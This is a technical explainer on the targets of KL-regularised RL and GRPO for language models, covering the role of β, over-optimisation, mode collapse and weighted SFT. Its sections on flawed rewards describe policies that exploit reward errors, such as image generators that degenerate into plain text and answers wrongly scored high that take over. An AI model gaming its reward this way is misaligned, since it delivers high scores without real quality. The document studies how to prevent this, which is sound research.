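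- If A > 0, the answer contributes A · min(ρ, 1 + ε).
- If A < 0, it contributes A · max(ρ, 1 − ε).

With ε = 0.2, clipping removes a good answer's contribution to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad answer's once its probability has fallen by 20%. On the first step ρ = 1, so clipping has no effect and PPO follows the plain gradient.

A tilt raises the probability of an answer with advantage 0.8 by a much larger factor than that of an answer with advantage 0.1. Clipping removes the incentive to raise either probability by more than 20%, so it can flatten differences between graded rewards. For answers with equal rewards, clipping may bring PPO closer to the tilt, which multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The common correct answer reaches the limit first, and the rare one can reach it too if the algorithm takes enough steps on the batch. But updates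 from other answers can still push a probability past the limit.

Because π_old changes with every batch, clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the base. Ten batches that each raise a probability by 20% would multiply it by 6.2. The KL penalty in InstructGPT's objective limits the distance from the base.

### What GRPO aims at

GRPO keeps the clipping but calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. In the four-answer example, σ = 0.4, so the advantages of 0.8 and −0.2 become 2 and −0.5.

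Dividing by σ changes the strength of the tilt but not its form, because all answers to the prompt have the same divisor. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, interpret the division as replacing β with βσ. As the policy moves away from the base and concentrates on answers with the same reward, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens.

Mroueh follows this effect through successive rounds. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that each round fully maximises the objective, with advantages from the previous round and a penalty towards the fixed base. Each round then produces an exponential tilt of the original base policy. The success rate p_n follows the recurrence

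odds(p_n) = odds(p₀) · exp( 1/(β σ_{n−1}) )

where odds(p) = p/(1 − p), and we ignore a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 2, the success rate in the four-answer example goes from 0.20 to 0.466, falls to 0.405 and settles at 0.409. Without the division by σ, it would settle at 0.292. With β = 0.5, the first round gives 0.974 and later rounds approach 1. Mroueh proves that any rate at which the recurrence settles is higher than the base policy's.

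Vojnovic and Yun reach a different target because they analyse the penalty as the original GRPO formula computes it. GRPO estimates the divergence by averaging u − log u − 1 over the sampled answers, where u = π₀(y)/π(y). This gives the right value for KL(π ‖ π₀) when the samples come from π. However, the algorithm treats the samples as fixed when it differentiates the estimate, so it misses how a change in the policy would change the samples. The resulting gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the order reversed. When the policy stops changing, it satisfies

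π(y) = π₀(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β )

where A is GRPO's advantage under the final policy. For small A/β this is close to exp(A/β), but for large values the two functions separate. The formula also requires every answer that keeps some probability to have an advantage below β.

We can separate the effects of the two changes by calculating the success rate that the four-answer policy converges to, again ignoring clipping. The table shows the results.

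| Penalty | Advantage divided by σ? | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π₀) | No | 0.649 | 0.9998 |
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) | No | 0.653 | 0.922 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) | Yes | about 1 | about 1 |
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Yes | 0.871 | 0.994 |

At β = 0.5, reversing the penalty alone barely changes the probabilities, while dividing by σ changes them a lot. At β = 0.1, the reversed penalty without the division leaves 7.8% of the probability on wrong answers, compared with 0.02% for the exponential tilt. In all four cases the two correct answers keep their 3:1 ratio, because each formula multiplies answers with equal rewards by the same factor.

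Vojnovic and Yun also show that multiplying each term of the penalty estimate by π(y)/π_old(y) corrects the gradient, which restores the exponential form. If the algorithm also stops dividing by σ, the target becomes essentially the one from the previous section.

Small groups add another distortion. In a group of two answers with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, regardless of how much the rewards differ. This doesn't matter when rewards are only 0 or 1, but it discards information when a reward network gives graded scores.

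Mroueh tested the recurrence on a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using grade-school mathematics problems and β = 0.1. One pass of GRPO over the training problems raised the average success rate on 1,319 test problems from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some problems, oscillated on others, and barely changed on those the base model never solved. These results broadly fit the theory.

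The measured success rates did not match the predicted ones. Since σ is at most 0.5, the recurrence at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by at least exp(20), or nearly 500 million. The success rate on almost every problem that the base model sometimes solved should therefore end near 100%. The gap between measured and predicted rates narrowed during training but did not close, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The experiment measured only success rates, so it doesn't show whether equally correct answers kept the same proportions relative to each other.

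The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* extends the comparison to forms of GRPO that mainly follow the latest model.

### When prompts share parameters

The test problems in Mroueh's experiment were not in the training set, so training could change the model's answers to them only through parameters that all problems share. The derivations so far exclude this effect because they use a separate table of logits for each prompt.

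Suppose a gradient step raises log π(y | x) for an answer y to prompt x. It changes the parameters by η A(x, y) ∇log π(y | x). To first order, the effect on some other answer y′ to another prompt x′ is

change in log π(y′ | x′) = η A(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)

With separate tables, the two gradients involve different parameters, so their dot product is zero, but in a neural network it is usually nonzero. If it is positive, rewarding an answer to one problem also encourages similar answers to other problems, whether or not those answers are correct for them.

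A model with one parameter is enough to show the effect. It answers two problems, each with long or short working, and its single logit sets the probability of long working on both. On problem 1, long working gets a reward of 1 and short working gets 0. On problem 2, long working gets 0 and short working gets 0.4. The base policy chooses each length half the time, and β = 0.5.

With separate logits, the model would use long working 88% of the time on problem 1 and 31% of the time on problem 2. With a shared logit, the probability must be the same on both problems. The average reward across the two problems is 0.5 for long working and 0.2 for short working, so the optimum multiplies the odds of long working by exp(0.3/0.5), which gives a probability of 0.646. On problem 2, the average reward falls from 0.20 to 0.142, even though this is the best policy the model can represent.

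Alfano and Rebeschini (2022), in *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization*, analyse a more general case, in which each logit is a weighted sum of features and all situations share the weights. An exact tilt would add η times the expected return to every logit, but the shared weights may make this impossible. Their algorithm finds the closest fit, which leaves an error that disappears when each situation has its own table.

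Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, builds a similar model with many strategies. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The policy is a set of weights w over strategies, which it uses for every prompt, and strategy j has an average success rate f_j across prompts. Liu proves that natural policy gradient produces

w_τ ∝ w₀ exp( τ f )

after training time τ. The exponential tilt therefore still holds, but over strategies and their average success. On a particular prompt, success can fall if the best strategy for it does badly elsewhere. Liu also proves that this can't happen when each prompt has an independent table and follows the exact gradient. The main use of the model is to study what gains in first-try success cost when the model gets many tries.

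The theorem includes a KL anchor of strength β, but in the proof β only sets the speed of training, and the tilt grows for as long as training continues. This is the behavior expected from a penalty on divergence from the previous policy. If the penalty were on divergence from the fixed base policy, the weights would still follow a tilt, but its strength would level off at 1/β.

Liu reports that GRPO's strategy weights stay within 0.0003 of the best-fitting tilt in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so this is a very close match. The result comes from numerical tests of the model, and Liu presents it as evidence rather than a theorem. Liu did not train a language model.

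The close match may also depend on how Liu's formula standardises advantages. It uses the standard deviation implied by the overall success rate, which scales all strategies alike and so mostly changes the speed. Real GRPO divides by each prompt's own standard deviation. A prompt with a 2% success rate has σ = 0.14, while one with a 50% success rate has σ = 0.5, so the same difference in reward counts 3.6 times as much on the harder prompt. This favours strategies that work on prompts the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Strategies would then follow a tilt by an average whose weights shift as success rates change, which need not match a tilt by f.

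Deep networks also add optimisation error. Chelu, Zahavy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* that practical algorithms solve each step only approximately, with a few gradient updates to the network's parameters, and that the convergence guarantees for the tabular case do not carry over.

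## What does the regularisation weight control?

The regularisation weight β sets how far the target distribution lies from the base policy. Changing β alone moves the target along a single curve, from the base policy at one end to a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answers at the other. The position on the curve for a given β depends on how much the rewards of the base policy's answers vary, so the same β can change the results substantially on one prompt and very little on another.

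### The reward-KL curve

The algebra is simpler with λ = 1/β, because λ = 0 then gives the base policy and a larger λ gives a stronger tilt:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp( λ r(y) ) / Z_λ

Let μ be the average reward under π_λ. The derivative of log Z_λ with respect to λ is μ, so

d log π_λ(y) / dλ = r(y) − μ

The right-hand side is the advantage of answer y under the tilted policy. Raising λ makes an answer more likely as long as it beats the current average. The average keeps rising, so a mediocre answer can gain probability at first and lose it later. The average reward itself changes at the rate

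dμ/dλ = Σ π_λ(y) ( r(y) − μ ) r(y) = Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under π_λ. To find the cost, take the logarithm of the tilt and average it over the policy's own answers, which gives KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) = λμ − log Z_λ. Differentiating this gives

dKL/dλ = μ + λ Var(r) − μ = λ Var(r)

Dividing the second rate by the first gives dKL/dμ = λ. At the optimum, a small increase in average reward raises the KL divergence by λ nats per unit of reward, so β is the reward gained per nat at the point where training should stop. Dymetman (2026) also proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that no policy with the same average reward as the optimum has a lower KL divergence from the base.

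Close to the base policy, where the reward has standard deviation σ, the average reward rises by about λσ² and the divergence by about λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

gain in reward ≈ σ √(2 KL)

If the base policy's rewards are normally distributed, the gain in average reward is exactly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence at any distance from the base policy, because tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean and leaves its variance unchanged. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward grew roughly in this proportion throughout RL training on human feedback, which Korbak and colleagues mention as a gap in their Bayesian account. The tilt may explain this finding if the rewards were roughly normal and the trained policies stayed close to the tilted distribution.

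The target approaches the base policy as β grows, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches the base policy restricted to the highest-reward answers, in their original proportions. With 0/1 rewards, this limit is the Bayesian posterior for a reliable checker. In the four-answer example, the divergence rises as β shrinks, towards an upper limit of −log 0.20 = 1.609 nats, where 0.20 is the base policy's success rate.

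When β is exactly zero, all policies that are always correct score equally, so putting all the probability on answer 3 scores as well as the 3:1 split. Using the split directly as the RL target doesn't work either, because KL(π ‖ target) is infinite for any policy that leaves some probability on a wrong answer, as practically every language model does.

### One setting, different prompts

Since the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) when rewards are 0 or 1, a base success rate of p becomes

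μ = p exp(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p exp(1/β) )

The table compares the four-answer prompt with one that the base policy solves once in a thousand attempts.

| Base success | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.957 |

At β = 0.5 the harder prompt's odds rise by the same factor of 7.4, but they start so low that success remains rare. The variance formula describes the same effect. For 0/1 rewards the variance is μ(1 − μ), which starts at 0.001 for the harder prompt and 0.16 for the easier one, so success on the harder prompt responds slowly to λ at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 1. The success rate reaches 50% when β = 1/log((1 − p)/p), which is 0.72 for the easier prompt and 0.145 for the harder one.

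A training run usually applies one β to thousands of prompts with very different success rates. A moderate β mostly raises the success rate on prompts that the model already solves fairly often. A small β also raises it on prompts that the model rarely solves, but approximating the resulting target policy takes many more samples from the base policy.

Dymetman argues that it would be better to choose a target success rate than to choose β. Reaching 90% takes β = 0.23 if the base policy succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite. Comparing two base models at the same β therefore mixes up how good they were before training and how much training changed them. Dymetman suggests estimating the base success rate from a batch of samples and solving for β.

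Early work on RL from human feedback chose a target KL divergence instead. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the controller from the first paper to apply the method to language models. After each update, the controller raised β if the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it if the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same distance from the base, which made them easier to compare. Current recipes mostly use a small fixed β or none at all.

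### Resetting the base policy

If a developer uses the result of each training round as the base for the next, the tilts compound, as they do in the robotics methods, and K rounds at weight β are equivalent to a single tilt at weight β/K. The columns of the table above therefore also show the success rates after 1, 2 and 10 rounds at β = 1.

The KL penalty within each round is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved from the original base. On the four-answer prompt, the policy ends the second round 0.121 nats from that round's base but 0.474 nats from the original base.

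Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, call this accumulated tilting and connect it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. They study diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. Some RL methods for these models keep updating the reference towards the current model, because a distant reference makes the training signal noisy, but the tilt then grows with every update. Many methods update the reference to a moving average of the model's parameters. The tilts then don't compound exactly, but Zhu and colleagues expect the overall tilt to keep growing, though more slowly.

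In one of their tests, the reward measured how legibly an image generator rendered requested text. When the reference followed the current model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the pretrained model became unstable. The images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well on the reward but left out the rest of the prompt. To counter this, they add a second KL penalty towards the original pretrained model. Strengthening this penalty slowed training and generally gave better-looking images.

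The test supports the idea that a moving reference allows harmful drift, but it doesn't confirm the effective weight of β/K, which assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum.

Their results also include an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, with and without a KL penalty. On the text task, accuracy was 0.92 with the penalty and 0.93 without it. The images' scores from a separate model that predicts human preferences were 0.95 with the penalty and 0.58 without it, compared with 0.87 for the generator before reinforcement learning. In this comparison, the penalty barely reduced the reward and prevented a substantial loss of image quality.

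### Training without the KL term

Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

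Without a penalty, how far the policy moves from the base policy depends on the step size and the number of steps. For natural policy gradient, λ is the product of the two, but there is no such simple rule for the plain gradient used in language-model training.

The table shows how much this matters for a prompt with one correct and one wrong answer. It gives the step size multiplied by the number of steps needed to raise the success rate to 50%, assuming exact gradients and very small steps.

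| Method | From 0.20 | From 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Plain gradient | 3.3 | 506 |
| Plain gradient, advantage divided by σ | 1.5 | 32 |

Under the plain gradient, the harder prompt takes about 150 times as long as the easier one. If the run stops once the success rate on the easier prompt reaches 50%, the rate on the harder one has barely changed. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, cuts the ratio to about 21. Early stopping in these methods therefore preserves the base policy's behavior most strongly on prompts where successes are rare.

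Clipping also slows the drift. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that PPO discourages moving away from the latest policy, so divergence from the initial policy grows much more slowly. Lambert shows a GRPO run with β = 0 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while divergence from the starting model rises and then fluctuates. Omitting the penalty therefore does not necessarily cause runaway drift in a run of ordinary length.

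Recent recipes for tool-using agents limit drift from the policy that generated the training samples. That policy can differ from the one being trained because sampling continues while the weights change, and because the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. In TMax, instability grew once conversations passed 10 assistant turns and was absent below 5. Several methods now leave out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. This keeps each update reliable but, like clipping, doesn't limit the total distance from the base policy.

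Another approach is to change the reward signal so that it eventually stops changing the policy. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) propose a variant of the advantage under which a fixed reward moves the policy a fixed amount from its starting point. This variant works in small tabular problems, but their results with neural networks were mixed.

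### When the reward is wrong

An answer whose score is too high by δ gets exp(δ/β) times its correct weight. For an error of 0.5, the factor is 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1.

We can add a fifth answer to the example to see how this affects the success rate. The answer is wrong, but a flaw in the scoring gives it 2 points. The base policy produces it with probability 0.001, so we lower the probability of answer 1 by the same amount.

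| β | KL from base | Average score | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 1.15 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 3.06 | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 6.81 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, as the variance formula guarantees. True success peaks at 78%, near β = 0.3, and then collapses as the flawed answer takes over. The calculation that gave the variance formula gives a rate for the true value V as well:

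d(average V)/dλ = Cov(r, V)

The covariance is taken under the tilted policy, so more optimisation helps as long as higher-scoring answers still tend to be better among the answers the current policy gives. This can stop being true during training, so checking a reward model only on samples from the base policy isn't enough.

Gao and colleagues studied this decline, known as over-optimisation, by training policies on imperfect proxy rewards and using a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier without changing the curve, so its effect resembled early stopping. One would expect this if runs with and without the penalty pass through roughly the same family of policies. Gao and colleagues also found a larger gap between proxy and gold scores with the penalty,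 which they set to zero in their other RL experiments.

They fitted the gold score with the curve

R = d ( a − b log d ), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger, so a policy has lost its whole gain when its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same form fits methods like DPO, so overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward network.

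#### Heavy-tailed errors

In these cases the policy must move some distance from the base policy before quality falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some errors can do damage even when the policy has barely moved. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Their result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The construction takes all the answers with a reward above t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each is worth more than t, together they add about c or more to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly

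(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r > t) )

If P(r > t) is t⁻³, then with c = 10 and t = 10,000 the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, and it goes to zero as t increases. If P(r > t) falls as exp(−t), the KL divergence stays near 10 nats however large t is.

When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can thus earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the base policy. If the extreme rewards come from errors, true quality doesn't improve. The exponential tilt doesn't prevent this, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β and the regularised objective has no maximum.

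By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality grows without bound as β goes to zero, provided it has no upper limit. They then examined the scores two open reward models gave to random token sequences and, for one model, to text from Llama 7B-chat. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

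The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and suggest that a link between the two explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation anyway. The five-answer example fits this explanation, because its rewards never exceed 2 and so can't be heavy-tailed, but the overrated answer is always wrong.

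Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce a different error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose reward is a capped profit, which gives it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A program that returns only 0 or 1 is also safer when it accepts some wrong answers. They receive the same reward as the correct answers it accepts, so the tilt doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are right, whatever the value of β. If accepted answers are right more often than rejected ones, true success on that prompt can only rise as β falls. A real training run can still do worse, because the plain gradient reinforces common accepted answers more than rare ones, and a trick that fools the program on one problem can spread to others through shared parameters. But the argument helps explain why developers who use checkable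 rewards have been able to drop the penalty.

### Diversity

β affects variety among good answers only when their rewards differ. With equal rewards, the two correct answers in the example keep their 3:1 ratio at any β. If the answer that is rarer under the base policy earns 1.1 points instead of 1, the ratio falls to 2.5:1 at β = 0.5 and 1.1:1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, that answer is over 7,000 times as likely as the other.

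*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that the objective's correct solution is often a less diverse policy. If two answers are equally likely under the base policy, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value. An answer with a higher reward but a lower base probability becomes the more likely one when β falls below the difference in rewards divided by the difference in base log-probabilities. In one of the paper's simulations, the formula predicts this switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference reversed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

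They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually the 1 that the base model already preferred. The target can explain a preference for 1, but not why the other number disappeared, unless the base model almost never produced it. Much of the collapse therefore probably came from the training algorithm's bias towards common answers.

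Their fix changes the rewards. Every answer y above a quality threshold receives

R(z) + β ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

where z is the good answer that the base policy finds most likely. In the tilt, the extra term cancels the base probability of y, so all good answers become equally likely. In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, answer 4 would get 1.55 points instead of 1, and both correct answers would end at 0.37. Many of the runs on the number task then produced 1 and 2 about equally often while still learning the required format.

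*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the resulting probabilities proportional to reward. Both proposals abandon the exponential tilt as the target, at least among good answers.

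A small β can also reduce diversity when the model can't represent its target. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of three, that count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. It can most easily produce a correct sequence by repeating a single token. At β = 0.2, the policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them. The base policy restricted to correct answers would give about half its probability to the other six correct sequences.

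A policy that conditions on both earlier tokens can represent the target, but gradient ascent from the base policy still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, even though the objective and its optimum were the same.

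## How can supervised training aim at the same target?

SFT would reach the RL stage's target if its training answers came from the exponential tilt. We can't sample from the tilt directly, but weighted SFT samples from the base policy and weights each answer by the exponential factor that defines the tilt. With a flexible enough model and enough data, this has the same optimum as regularised RL, although it minimises the KL divergence with the arguments in the opposite order and follows a different path during training.

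### From the target to a weighted loss

The SFT loss on answers drawn from the target π* is KL(π* ‖ π) plus a constant, so minimising that divergence means maximising the average log-probability of those answers. Substituting the formula for π* gives

Σ π*(y) log π(y) = Σ π₀(y) w(y) log π(y), where w(y) = exp( A(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the base policy's own answers. Using weighted samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another is known as importance sampling. Mu and colleagues base DRIFT on this derivation. For single answers, the procedure is:

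1. Sample K answers to each prompt from the base policy.
2. Score each answer.
3. Estimate Z(x) as the mean of exp(r/β) over the prompt's K answers.
4. Divide each answer's exp(r/β) by that estimate to get its weight.
5. Run SFT, multiplying the loss on every token of an answer by the answer's weight.

Rewards and advantages give the same weights, because the baseline cancels in step 4.

In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, Z is 1.527. A wrong answer gets a weight of 0.670/1.527 = 0.44, and a correct one gets 4.953/1.527 = 3.24. If 1,000 samples matched the base probabilities exactly, answers 1 to 4 would appear 500, 300, 150 and 50 times. Their total weights would be 220, 132, 487 and 162, which are the target probabilities times 1,000. The wrong answers still have positive weights, so minimizing their loss terms alone would raise their probability. Their probability falls anyway because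 the correct answers have larger weights and the probabilities must add up to one.

Fan derives the same loss but leaves out the division by Z(x) in the practical version. As in the robotics regressions, this lets high-reward prompts dominate the loss. At β = 0.1, a prompt with a 20% success rate has about 190 times the total weight of one with a 0.1% success rate. Using advantages instead of rewards reduces the ratio to about 26, and dividing by Z(x) makes the total weights equal.

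Estimating Z(x) from a few samples introduces another error. With K samples, the weights for a prompt add up to K, so no answer can have a weight above K. On the prompt with a 0.1% success rate, a correct answer should have a weight of 957 at β = 0.1, but with eight samples it gets at most 8. Mu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for a fixed absolute error in Z(x) grows as exp(2R/β), where R is the highest reward. This bound overstates the problem for 0/1 rewards, because Z(x) also grows as β shrinks, and its relative error levels off at the relative error of the estimated success rate.

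The derivation would weight every turn of a conversation, but DRIFT trains only on the last answer, because a conversation stops at the first correct answer and all earlier ones are therefore wrong. Every training example from before the final permitted turn is thus a correct answer. At those turns, the model learns the base policy restricted to correct answers regardless of β, which only changes the weight of each conversation.

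Fan also describes a version that weights each token by its own exponentiated advantage. With ordinary advantages, this loss trains the model toward the one-step tilt from the two-token example instead of the full target.

Conversely, any data distribution q that covers the same answers as the base policy π₀ is the exponential tilt of π₀ for the reward β log(q/π₀). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward to make a mixture of two Gaussians the exact target of RL. The reward is positive for outputs that are less likely under the base policy than under the target, and negative for those that are more likely.

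### Two orders of the same divergence

Regularised RL minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is an average over the model's own answers, so estimating it requires new samples whenever the model changes. Weighted SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which is an average over the fixed target π*, so one dataset can be used for the whole run. Dymetman notes that a 2021 paper already framed fine-tuning as minimising KL(target ‖ model), a year before Korbak and colleagues stated that regularised RL is equivalent to minimising KL(model ‖ target).

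*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes sampling from the target as intractable and approximates KL(π* ‖ π) within each group of answers sampled for a prompt. It contrasts this with FlowRL, which learns the normaliser but still minimises the divergence in the order RL uses, KL(π ‖ π*).

If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target exactly, that setting minimises both divergences. Otherwise, minimising one can give a different model from minimising the other. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how the results usually differ. KL(π* ‖ π) is large when the model gives little probability to answers that are likely under the target, so minimising it tends to spread the model over all of them. KL(π ‖ π*) penalises the model only for answers it gives, so the model can concentrate on some of the good answers and give the rest little probability.

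A two-parameter model shows how large the difference can be. An answer consists of two tokens, each A or B, and is correct if they match. The base policy produces all four answers equally often. The trained model must choose the two tokens independently, so its parameters are the probabilities of A in the first and second positions. The table shows the best such model under each order at β = 0.25.

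| | Target | Minimum of KL(model ‖ target) | Minimum of KL(target ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.491 | 0.958 | 0.25 |
| AB | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| BA | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| BB | 0.491 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.50 |
| KL(model ‖ target) | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| KL(target ‖ model) | 0 | 3.09 | 0.60 |

RL reaches a 96% success rate by almost always answering AA, though almost always answering BB would score equally well. Weighted SFT stays at the base policy because each token in the target is A half the time, and a model that can't link the two tokens fits this best by choosing each one at random. For β of 0.5 or more, RL would also stay at the base policy.

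Language models condition each token on the ones before it, so they don't have this limitation. It's harder to say which targets a real network fails to represent, and so how much the order of the divergence matters in practice. SFT can also preserve less of what a model already knows than RL does, despite its tendency to spread probability. Lambert's book describes a model with one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. The RL order can move the second peak and leave the first alone, while the SFT order takes probability away from the first.

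Close to the target the two orders nearly agree. Write π(y) = π*(y)(1 + δ(y)), with δ small. Expanding the logarithms gives the same leading term in both cases:

KL(π ‖ π*) ≈ KL(π* ‖ π) ≈ ½ Σ π*(y) δ(y)²

Mu and colleagues prove that the remaining difference is of third order. In the four-answer example, the divergences between the base policy and the target are 0.423 in the RL order and 0.474 in the SFT order. For a policy closer to the target, with probabilities 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.125, the divergences are 0.046 and 0.045.

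Mu and colleagues present this as support for weighted SFT when the model can't represent the target exactly. The support is limited because the model must still get close to the target, which the two-token model can't do. The proof also requires the model's total deviation to be smaller than about half the probability of the target's rarest answer. Long answers have such tiny probabilities that a trained language model is unlikely to meet this condition.

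### Filtered SFT as a lower bound on reward

Filtered SFT has a separate justification that doesn't involve β. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximises a lower bound on the average reward. Let u = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The average reward of π is then an average over base-policy answers:

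J = Σ π₀(y) r(y) u(y)

For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. If rewards are never negative, then

J ≥ Σ π₀(y) r(y) ( 1 + log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) )

With 0/1 rewards, only correct samples remain in the sum. The terms without π are constant, so maximising the bound means maximising the log-probability of those samples, which is filtered SFT. The paper then drops the constants. This doesn't change which π maximises the right-hand side, but that side is now never positive, so the inequality holds trivially.

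With the constants in place, we can compare the bound with the actual success rate in the four-answer example.

| Policy | u for correct answers | Lower bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 3.24 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Base restricted to correct answers | 5 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The bound is exact at the start and loosens as the model changes, because u grows much faster than its logarithm. But a loose bound can still be highest for the best policy, as it is here for the policy in the last row, which is always correct.

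Qin and Springenberg give an example where filtering falls short, in which a player chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the right lever always gives a reward of 1. The data come from pulling each lever equally often. After discarding the failures, two thirds of the remaining examples are right pulls. SFT on these examples produces a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6, while the best policy always pulls right and gets an average reward of 1.

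The shortfall arises because the reward is random even after the player has chosen. Exponential weights don't remove the shortfall. As β approaches zero, the average weight of a right pull approaches twice that of a left pull, so weighted SFT also gets at most 5/6. This problem doesn't arise when the reward comes from a program that always gives the same answer the same score.

Their remedy is to compare the model with a more recent policy q instead of the base. Applying the same inequality to π/q gives

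J ≥ Σ π₀(y) · ( q(y)/π₀(y) ) · r(y) · ( 1 + log( π(y)/q(y) ) )

This method, called importance-weighted SFT, is still SFT on the same filtered dataset, but each example now has the weight q(y)/π₀(y). The bound is exact when π = q, so q should follow the model during training. In the lever example, each complete round of training doubles the odds of pulling right, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94. The policy thus approaches the unregularised RL optimum, with no fixed β to keep it near the base.

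The weights are hard to use for long answers because they multiply across tokens. If q gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the base does, the answer's weight is about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore let q lag behind the model and clip or smooth the weights. In their main language-model experiment, the example answers came from Google's Gemini, whose probabilities they didn't have, so they used the starting model in place of π₀. With that substitution, the weights are a heuristic and the bound doesn't guarantee the result.

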